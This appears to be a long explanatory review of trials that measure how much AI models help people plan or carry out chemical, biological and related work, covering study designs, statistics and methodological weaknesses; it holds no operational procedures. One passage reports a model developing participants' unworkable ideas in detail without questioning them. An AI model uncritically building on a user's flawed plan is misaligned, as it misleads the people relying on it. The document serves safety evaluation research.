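Participants in a protocol trial write plans for something that experts already know how to do. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic also tested whether a model could help people design new biological workflows. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs worked for up to 20 hours over three days, some with the model and some with only the internet. Several experts, including former government staff, graded their reports.

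People with the model earned about twice as many points as people without it. The graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, and Opus 4.6 did not do statistically significantly better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided in advance that a concerning result would require both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. It saw a large difference but no full successes, which is consistent with a tool that improves ordinary work but doesn't supply the creative idea the plans lacked.

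A similar exercise with Mythos Preview is harder to interpret as a measure of uplift. Ten biologists with PhD-level training used the model for up to 16 hours, and outside experts judged how feasible each plan was and how much the model had contributed. Anthropic describes no control group, so the graders had to imagine what each person would have written without the model. They also noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes developed it in detail without questioning it, a fault that would be hard to see in a score.

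### Smaller control groups

Control groups in Anthropic's published trials have become smaller as the models have become more capable. The trial of Opus 4.5 had 11 people working without the model, and the trial of Mythos Preview had six. In a chemistry trial described in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, seven PhD chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group but gives no scores. With only three people in the control group, one unusually able or careless chemist could account for much of the result.

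That card also reports a different kind of comparison, in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, spent 16 hours on a defensive problem in plant biology. Three of the biologists were specialists in the field and three were generalists. All six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise tested whether the model could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and calls it the strongest evidence from any single test that the model might replace rare expertise. If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the ranking is consistent with the groups being equal. But six teams are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for specialists.

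Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 with five teams, and this time the two specialist teams did slightly better. The same graders could not reliably tell specialist work from generalist work, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists using the model can largely close the gap with specialists, who keep a small edge because they notice technical details, such as a trade-off between parts of the solution that the model had not mentioned. This reading fits both exercises and is more plausible than the view that the model completely removes the advantage of expertise.

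Neither exercise measured what the teams could have done without a model. After the first, graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. After the second, seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without it. These answers may be right, but people who have just used a tool for 16 hours will find it hard to judge how they would have done without it. Having a few teams work without the model would have provided much better evidence.

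Individual expert ratings also vary widely. In separate red teaming of Mythos 5.1, chemistry experts developed plans with the model and rated how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it was no more help than a textbook or a simple web search. The experts were rating work they had done themselves, so neither blinding nor a second marker could moderate their opinions.

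### Starting from scratch or improving a plan

Amazon's study is far larger than any of these trials and covers all four CBRN fields. Its researchers worked with Nemesys Insights, which had earlier helped write the biosecurity prompts that a web search can't easily answer. They invited more than 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and the study ended with 527 usable participants, whom the paper also calls teams. Most had to have passed at least one relevant college course without completing a relevant degree, but the nuclear part had no minimum.

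The participants were divided among three groups.

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes a plan with the internet only | Revises the same plan with the model |
| B | Writes a plan with the internet only | Does not return |
| C | Writes a plan with the model | Does not return |

This design separates two ways a model can help. The researchers measured help with planning from scratch, which the paper calls generative uplift, by comparing group C with everyone who had worked without the model on the first day. They measured help with improving a plan, or revisionist uplift, by comparing group A's revised plans with its original ones.

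The two can differ because someone who doesn't know how to do a task needs the model to set out the steps, while someone who has already written them down may only need it to notice a mistake. Some of Anthropic's graders observed that a model wrote well but rarely questioned its user. Such a model could be good at setting out steps but poor at noticing mistakes.

The second comparison has a serious weakness because nobody revised a plan without the model. Group A had four more hours on the second day and returned to its work after a break, which would help most people improve a plan somewhat. The measured gain therefore combines the model's help with the benefit of extra time. Bringing group B back for a second day with only the internet would have separated the two effects.

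The first comparison is cleaner because both groups had six hours. But the paper calls the study a randomized trial without explaining how people were randomized. It describes only an attempt to give the three groups similar levels of experience with language models. If the groups differed in some other way, such as motivation or scientific background, that difference could explain part of the gap between them.

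### Scoring the Amazon plans

At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan. The technical experts judged accuracy, completeness and the chance that each stage would succeed, while the operational experts judged the non-scientific parts. When two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a likelihood scale, the researchers brought in another expert. They then averaged all the ratings.

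Facilitators removed any sentence in which a participant mentioned the model, so that graders would not know who had used it. The paper calls the grading "double-blind", although participants knew which tools they had. Graders also scored each stage as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. This keeps one early mistake from lowering every later score and shows where a model helps. However, high scores for individual stages don't show that the whole plan would work, and the experts rated the whole plan separately.

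One grading instruction may have hidden some of the model's effect. Because participants had only a few hours, the researchers told technical experts not to penalise brief notes if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied the details. Supplying details is one of the things language models do best, so a grader who gives unassisted writers credit for details they left out will see less difference between the groups.

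The researchers counted uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, the gain was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the scale (one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points on a scale of likelihood). Both conditions had to hold for planning from scratch and for improving a plan.

The rule sets a minimum size because a trivial gain can be statistically significant in a large study. It also requires statistical significance because an impressive gain in a small study can be due to chance. The 0.88-point gain in accuracy that OpenAI saw among experts in 2024 was not significant, and it would have been too small even if it had been.

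Requiring success in both comparisons is harder to justify. Using a model to write a first plan and using it to repair an existing one are different threats, and either could matter alone. If a model helped novices write a good plan from scratch but could not improve that plan, the verdict under this rule would be no material uplift. Because of this requirement and the Bonferroni correction, a positive verdict is fairly strong evidence of uplift, but a negative verdict is weak evidence against it.

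### Expert-level instructions without material uplift

Experts also rated the quality of the instruction that participants had received from the model on a four-level scale, from far short of expert to beyond expert. The next table shows their ratings alongside the verdict on material uplift.

| Field | Plans written or revised with the model | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Met the criterion for material uplift |
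|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

Experts gave high ratings to 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological plans, but only the radiological plans met the criterion for uplift. An evaluator who had measured only the quality of instruction would have judged the two fields about equally worrying.

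Either the internet was just as good as the model, or participants couldn't use the model's advice. In the first case a better model may change little, but in the second a model that gives clearer explanations might help a great deal. The published results don't show which explanation is right for chemistry. The experts rated only the model's instruction, not what the control group learned from the web.

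The ratings can't explain the radiological result either. The researchers' top priority for further work was to find out where and why the model had helped in that field.

Two other criteria in the study are also weak measures of added ability. The first was whether the conversations contained technical instruction, which the researchers detected by searching for keywords. At least 96% of cases passed in every field, so this criterion could not distinguish between them. The second compared the experts' average estimates of success with how often real plots had succeeded in the past. For the delivery of a weapon, experts gave assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of success, below the historical threshold of 55%, and assisted radiological plans a 23% chance, above the threshold of 7%. Much of that contrast comes from the difference between the thresholds, and the radiological one is based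 on just three successes in 42 known plots. The second criterion also doesn't compare assisted plans with plans written without the model.

The results support measuring the two kinds of help separately, because a single averaged score would have hidden two findings. In at least one field, the model made plans better in one comparison and worse in the other, and both changes were statistically significant. In chemistry, it came close to the threshold for improving the operational side of existing plans but showed no scientific uplift.

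### Problems in the published account

The positive verdict on the radiological field is difficult to check. The stated rule requires at least one measure to improve enough in both comparisons, but the text emphasises technical gains in planning from scratch and doesn't identify a measure that met the rule. On one overall measure, the technical experts' average estimate of success was 28% for plans written from scratch with the model and 17% for plans revised with it. These figures don't contradict the verdict, because the rule concerns gains over each comparison group and any single measure can qualify. They suggest that the model helped mainly with new plans.

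Some of the paper's numbers don't match. The group sizes in the results add up to 531 participants, four more than the stated 527. The conclusion mentions 67 experts, but the methods list 46 technical and 32 operational experts, for a total of 78. Double counting probably explains the difference in the number of experts. The paper says that the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, and if all 11 radiological experts also served as the 11 nuclear experts, the total would be exactly 67.

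The labels of the criteria are more confusing. The paper labels the criterion for material uplift C0 in most places and C4 in others, and it labels the one for reliability both C3 and C6. A note under the main results attaches the 70% threshold for technical instruction to the wrong criterion. The paper also describes the experts as rating the quality of instruction in plans in some places and in conversations in others, so it is unclear what the 19% to 69% are percentages of. These problems don't reverse any verdict, but a reader who wants to reuse the framework would have to guess at several definitions.

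The thresholds also depended on judgement. The researchers chose the 10% cut-off for expert-level instruction and the 70% cut-off for technical content after discussion with their experts. They do not explain how they arrived at the rule that a gain must reach 10% of the scale to qualify. More fields might have qualified at 5%, and perhaps none would have at 20%. If the researchers published the size of every gain with a confidence interval, readers could apply their own threshold.

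The researchers left out people with more training, partly because those people's existing skill would inflate the measured effect. A control group with the same training would have removed that problem, as it did in 2024 when OpenAI ran separate comparisons for experts and students. The researchers' stronger reason was that most companies' safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them. But the study therefore doesn't measure how much the model would help a trained scientist, and OpenAI's results suggest that it could help them more than people with less training.

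After the trial, Amazon added training examples aimed at the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updated the system that filters the model's inputs and outputs. Its researchers report that the model scored below every threshold when retested with the same framework. They give no scores or group sizes for the retest, so readers can't tell whether the model fell far below the thresholds or just under them, or whether the retest was large enough to distinguish the two.

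## Trials in a real laboratory

Experts who grade a written protocol are predicting whether it would work. In a wet lab, which is a physical laboratory, participants carry out the procedure themselves and their samples show whether it worked.

Laboratory work also tests whether participants can find the right equipment, keep their samples clean, notice when something has gone wrong and decide what to try next, which a plan doesn't show. Graders can therefore overestimate a clumsy person with a good plan, or underestimate a persistent one who makes a poor plan work by repeating the step that failed. In their review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg thought that physical trials would probably be needed to answer the people most sceptical of the risk.

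### Two small pilots

Anthropic had run a hands-on pilot by September 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a much larger trial and lists the pilot among earlier laboratory studies that were very small, very short or both.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes another trial, run by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, low-hazard three-day procedure. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone had up to two attempts.

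| Outcome | Internet only (5 people) | With the model (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

The model group led on every measure, but never by more than two people. The final test confirmed five successes among the ten participants. Because five is odd, the two equal groups could not tie, so the model group would have led half the time even if the model were useless.

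Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what novices could do unaided. The Los Alamos researchers found that the procedure left little room for a model to improve on the baseline, since most of the internet group finished it. They cautioned against treating this as settled because of the help they had given. They recommend procedures that few or none of the comparison group can complete. Such procedures can reveal a large benefit from a model, but if they are so hard that most people with models also fail, a moderate benefit is almost impossible to detect.

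The pilot was more useful for what the observers noticed than for its pass rates. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model largely avoided this error, but its users complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. Pass rates would not have revealed either problem. The researchers argue that studies like theirs should aim for this kind of description, because people and circumstances vary too much for a formal test of significance. Their advice suits a study of ten people, but a developer deciding how strongly to safeguard a model also needs to know how much the model helps.

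### 153 novices over eight weeks

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tried to measure that effect in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. On a reasoning test that most of them took at the end, they averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population, so they probably learned faster than most people.

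An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic offered in mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Software blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Everyone had already completed a four-hour course in using language models, so unequal training could not explain any difference in results.

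The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate, so nobody used the product of one in the next.

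Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock list that mixed useful materials with irrelevant ones, and unlimited attempts.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not. Participants labelled each sample with a secret code, and two couriers, who played no part in the assessment, delivered samples from both groups in mixed batches.

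The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began. They later lowered the success threshold for virus production because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original one. They did not yet know who was in each group when they made this change, which could otherwise have biased the trial.

### Four successes against five

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

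| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

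With so few successes, one or two people could change the main result. If two more people with models had finished, the success rate with models would have been 1.18 times the rate without them, instead of 0.79 times. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, the confidence interval includes effects ranging from models lowering that rate to 1.6% to models raising it to 17%.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. They chose the size of the trial to give it a 90% chance, known as its statistical power, of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. The power fell sharply because almost everyone failed. At the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise success to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise success to about 17%. The result is fairly good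 evidence that the models did not transform novices' chances, but it is weak evidence on whether they helped moderately.

A few able or persistent people also accounted for most of the successes. In the internet group, 18% completed DNA assembly and 12% completed virus production, which they could attempt only after succeeding at cell culture. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about 2% would have completed both, but three times that share did. Chance could easily have put one or two more of these people in either group.

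Cell culture gives the clearest sign of a benefit, because more than half of the participants succeeded at it. Participants with models succeeded almost 14 percentage points more often than those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% with models and 63% without, and p fell to 0.025.

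That second result is weaker than it looks. It excludes people who dropped out, which partly undoes the random assignment because they may have left for reasons connected with the tools they had. The test also looked only for an improvement, and one that also looked for worse performance would give a p-value of roughly 0.05. The researchers didn't correct for testing four tasks separately, arguing that each measured a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

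### Pooling the five tasks

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks. Their statistical model has roughly this form:

log-odds of success = task + person + effect × M

Here M is 1 for someone with access to the language models and 0 for someone without. The first term allows for differences in difficulty between tasks, and the second for differences in ability between people. The effect of access can differ between tasks, but the calculation pulls the five effects towards their average, most strongly where there is little data. The many successes at cell culture therefore help to steady the estimates for tasks that few people completed.

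For a typical task of this kind, the pooled risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value lies in that range with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The estimated probability that models helped at all was about 86%.

The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence, although the raw count gave 0.79. The estimate was higher than the raw count because it drew on tasks at which people with models had done better. Using results from other tasks is reasonable if models help by similar amounts on every task, but it is riskier if they are bad at one of the core tasks, as they may have been at DNA assembly, because failing one core task means failing the whole sequence.

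The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered beforehand, but it uses far more of the data. A modest benefit is a better guess than no benefit, and an average benefit above about 2.6-fold is unlikely for novices using those models on similar tasks.

### Getting further without finishing

A person who fails at the last step looks the same in a success rate as one who never starts. The researchers therefore split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each. A larger share of the model group did so on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17, apparently because it divides the tasks differently.)

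Results on the 21 steps are not independent, because people reach a late step by completing earlier ones. If a few more people in one group make a start, that group can stay ahead at every later step. A second analysis therefore used only the furthest step each person reached. The estimated probability that models had helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

People with AI models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. This average counts anyone still trying at the end as having taken the full eight weeks, so the six-day difference reflects a higher success rate as well as greater speed. The researchers found no clear difference in speed for the other core tasks.

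If people who reached a late step in the eight-week trial would have succeeded with more time, their further progress would matter more in the real world than it did in the trial. The trial can't show whether they would have. A late step may be where most people get stuck, however long they have.

### How participants used the models

Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They spent more time with the models than with any single website, but both groups most often named YouTube as helpful, ahead of any individual model. Videos can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

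The models could also interpret photographs, which might have helped with the same problems, but 40% of the group never uploaded an image. In a post for the evaluator METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors gives this as a possible reason the trial understated what the models could do. A trial's results depend on both the model's ability and its users' skill at drawing it out, and users may improve with practice or better tools built around the model.

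People who used AI models more were not clearly more likely to succeed. For each typical increase in use, the odds of succeeding at cell culture were 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the interval is also consistent with a strong link, and people may use a model more because they are struggling, which would hide any benefit.

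Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to believe that the models were helping them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the first group's growing scepticism probably reflects their experience with the models more than the difficulty of the work. Their opinions are still a poor measure of uplift, because they did slightly better on most tasks than the group without models.

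### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of them from 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
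|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models. The virologists' forecast for unaided novices was more than four times too high. Specialists may forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner, although 17 people are too few to show that virologists in general make this mistake.

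The result changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small drop is sensible, because the trial made large effects less plausible but did not rule out moderate ones.

The same respondents expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that scores on knowledge tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so these forecasts may also be too low. The respondents made their forecasts before anyone had closely examined why so many participants failed.

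### Wrong choices counted as right

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published that examination. They read participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the participants' laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on an early part of the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right items from a list and the right method for combining them. People could do this entirely at a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

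In the original trial, the researchers had counted this step as an almost complete success. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. If all 56 had the right materials, 21% of them succeeded at the hands-on work, which suggests that most people failed for lack of manual skill.

But many of the 56 people had requested several items, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed what each person used in their final attempt.

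| Stage reached by people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the correct items | 33 |
| Also used the correct method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the hands-on step, because everyone else attempted something that could not work. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41%), about twice the earlier figure.

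The overall success rate is a product of the rates at each stage:

12/77 = (60/77) × (29/60) × (12/29) ≈ 0.78 × 0.48 × 0.41 ≈ 16%

Among people who requested materials, choosing correctly was almost as hard as carrying out the work. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%.

That projection is optimistic. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able, so the others might have failed in the laboratory at a higher rate. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe the success rate at the hands-on step as "as high as" 41%. All these counts come from the group with models. They help explain why people in that group failed, but they don't show whether the models led people to choose worse than they would have with the internet alone.

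The trial's original report found that participants who could use models requested their first materials sooner than those who couldn't, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. This is consistent with the frequent wrong advice in the transcripts.

Reading the transcripts also shows how accurately the models answered novices, who often didn't know what information the model needed. Ordinary tests can't measure this because evaluators usually write clear questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor questions much worse than 2026 models do, and that the 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

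That expectation is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that the better advice raises success in the laboratory. More people would probably start with the right items and method, but they would still have to carry out the work. In 2025, at least 17 of the 29 people who started that way failed.

### How much tacit knowledge protects

The reanalysis is relevant to an older debate about whether a lack of tacit knowledge would stop a novice from making a biological weapon, even with explanations from a model.

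The trial gives good evidence that laboratory work remains difficult even when materials and equipment are provided. Participants had 156 hours in a well-equipped laboratory, and the organisers had already obtained the materials and set up the equipment. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. In the computer-based study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), novices using AI models from about the same period as those in the trial did far better than novices without them. The contrast suggests that laboratory work requires more than good answers. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the two studies and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

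The best counterargument is that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) ranks these skills by difficulty.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
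| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which many people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and around 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year.

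These examples show that ordinary people can learn the skills, but most of those students had teachers, which a lone novice wouldn't have. The time estimates are based on the roughly 60 years of combined experience of SecureBio's scientists, not on a study of people learning alone.

However, the trial supports part of their case. Cell culture depends on clean technique and on judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet group taught themselves to do it within eight weeks. The researchers say this was much higher than they had anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when calculating the trial's size. Cell culture was also the task with the strongest evidence that models helped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't learn practical skills from text.

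The two sides disagree most about which skills a dangerous project would need. If basic technique is enough, the barrier may last only weeks or months for a determined person, and the eight-week trial was too short to test this. If the project needs someone to diagnose unfamiliar failures, the barrier could last years, unless models become able to diagnose them. Low completion rates fit both views. The reanalysis rules out only the simplest reading of the trial, that novices had all the information they needed and failed because of poor manual technique. The trial also did not measure what happens when trained staff or laboratory robots do the handling, which *From Protocol to Pipette* describes as the next important thing to test.

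### Novices or experts

Some critics object that the trial studied beginners. They argue that a model which knows a lot of biology will help trained biologists first, because they ask better questions and spot wrong answers. By the time a beginner can succeed with a model, people with some training may have been benefiting for years. Some past attackers had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited people with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the letter attacks of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

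The usual reply is that novices are far more numerous. Which group matters more depends on the number of people (N), each person's chance of success (P) and the harm from each success (h), which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of success and five trained people each have a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is then 1 among the novices and 0.5 among the trained people. A model that doubled the novices' chance would add one expected success, as would a model that tripled the trained people's chance. Small changes to these numbers would make either group more important, and nobody knows the real ones. Experts may also cause more harm with each success.

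The argument for early warning doesn't depend on those numbers. If experts do benefit first, trials of experts would give developers more time to strengthen safeguards, even if novices turned out to be the larger danger. But experts may use a model to save time on work they could already do, and the time saved might not predict when a novice could do the work at all. Testing both groups on the same tasks would show how closely the two groups' gains are linked.

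Active Site's trial found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from the models at cell culture. This is only a weak test of whether experience helps people use a model, because the estimate was imprecise and nobody in the trial had much experience. The finding therefore can't be extended to professional biologists.

The published hands-on trials have all used novices, partly because experts are harder to study. METR notes in its post that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is difficult to define when the task is original research instead of an established procedure. Research that could lead to new dangers also needs stricter oversight. Experts differ more from one another than novices do, so a trial needs either more of them or a design in which each person does one task with a model and a similar task without it. Half would use the model first,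 so that practice favoured neither condition. The researchers would have to find two equally difficult tasks, and what participants learned in the first could still affect how they did in the second, as may have happened with the novices who answered benchmark questions.

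## Why uplift studies are hard to run and interpret

Recruiting experts is one of many difficulties in running uplift trials. Researchers rarely write about these difficulties, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run such trials or were running them. Only one worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others, so the interviews are a better guide to research at universities and independent institutes than to testing inside companies. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, because of security or commercial concerns.

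Paskov and colleagues group the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity means the study measured the right thing. Internal validity means the model caused the difference between the groups, and external validity means the result carries over to other people, settings and models. Improving one often weakens another. An eight-week laboratory study resembles real learning more closely than one supervised afternoon does, but it gives participants more chances to break the rules and companies more time to replace the models.

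### Did the study measure the right thing?

A malicious actor can often cause the same harm by several routes, but a study can usually test only one or two. One interviewee stressed that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Even within a route, several laboratory techniques may work, but researchers may be able to afford the equipment for only one. If a model's advice calls for a different technique, participants can't follow it, even if it would have worked with the right equipment.

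A task must also resemble the activity it stands for. Laboratory studies replace dangerous agents with harmless ones, which may be easier or harder to work with. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* were highly sceptical that tasks done entirely on paper or a computer could stand in for a real threat, more so than they were of laboratory studies. Their criticism applies to every trial in which experts grade written plans.

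The interviewees' main remedy is a shared library of tasks to which many organisations contribute. Before a study starts, its designers would ask subject experts and decision-makers how well the task represents the real activity and what each possible result would imply. Recording the answers in advance makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as the product of an unrealistic task. Paskov and colleagues note that a standard library could also lead researchers to focus on whatever is easiest to measure. A widely shared task might also end up in models' training data.

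A baseline without AI is hard to define now that ordinary software contains it. Search engines place AI-written summaries above their results, so the comparison group in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had to use a search tab that omits these summaries. Researchers can block summaries and chatbots, but they can't remove every AI-written page from the results.

An internet without AI is a sensible baseline for measuring how much AI has added overall. A company deciding whether to release one more model may care more about what that model adds to the tools people already have, including other companies' models. This second comparison will usually show less uplift, and a reader who confuses it with the first could conclude that a model is harmless when it is only no more dangerous than its competitors. Practitioners therefore want studies to state which tools the model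 is replacing and to adopt standard baselines for common settings.

Comparing each model only with the one before can hide a large change. Suppose that 4% of novices succeed at a task and each new model raises the success rate by half. Over four releases, the rate rises from 4% to 6%, 9%, 13.5% and then about 20%. No single increase looks dramatic, but novices end up succeeding five times as often. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. Also comparing each model with the original baseline would reveal the trend.

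Models can also change during a study. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests under the same name, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the model group gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in that group gained access at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. But the result reflects a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them.

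Companies could keep a model from changing during a study by guaranteeing researchers a fixed, clearly labeled version. If a company didn't want to release that version, researchers could use it in a secure environment. One drawback of a fixed version is that a real attacker would switch to a better model as soon as one came out.

### Did the model cause the difference?

In a drug trial, patients in the control group can rarely get hold of the drug. In an uplift trial, people in the comparison group can often open a chatbot on their phones. Any benefit they get from it raises the baseline and makes the uplift look smaller. If a share c of the comparison group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the model group does, then

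measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. If a quarter of the comparison group cheats by using the model, that group's success rate rises to 15%. The difference between the groups falls from 20 percentage points to 15, and the risk ratio falls from 3 to 2.

Active Site tried to keep AI help from reaching the internet group by providing laptops and phones, blocking AI tools and messaging apps, and putting the two groups in separate rooms. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to help them study. Excluding them did not change any conclusion, but others may have used AI without admitting it. Paskov and colleagues report that some practitioners let participants confess without penalty after the study.

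Real attackers may be highly motivated, so a realistic study would pay participants more for doing well. But a bonus also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid no bonus, so their participants may have been less motivated than real attackers.

Participants can also affect one another without cheating. A participant with access to a model may pass on a useful tip over lunch. In a shared laboratory, one person may contaminate equipment and ruin the next person's samples. Staggering sessions and recruiting from many places reduces this contact.

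Differences in participants' skill with AI can also distort a comparison. Random assignment balances skill on average, but in a small study most of the practised users may land in one group by chance. Researchers can measure skill beforehand, sort people into bands and randomise within each band. They can also train everyone to use AI. Training only the group that gets the model is risky, because participants might learn some of the science along with the software.

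Participants always know whether they have a model, so their expectations can affect their performance. People who have one may try harder because they expect to succeed, and those without one may get discouraged. Researchers can hide group assignments from the people who assess the results, as Active Site did, but that doesn't change what participants expect. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether the effect of expectations is an error to remove or a normal part of using AI. It seems reasonable to count the encouragement people get from having a model, since a real attacker would feel it too, but not the disappointment of being in the comparison group. That disappointment exists only because of the experiment, and it makes the model look more useful than it is.

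### When success is rare in both groups

Paskov and colleagues leave statistical estimation out of their three categories, because the interviewees' problems were mostly about design. But a well-designed study can still miss a real effect because too few people succeed. For two equal groups, an approximate formula gives the number of people needed in each for 80% statistical power at the usual 5% significance level:

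n ≈ 7.8 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ is the rate with it. The top of the fraction measures how much results vary by chance. The bottom is the squared difference between the two rates, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people if the variation stays the same.

In each row of the table, the model doubles the success rate.

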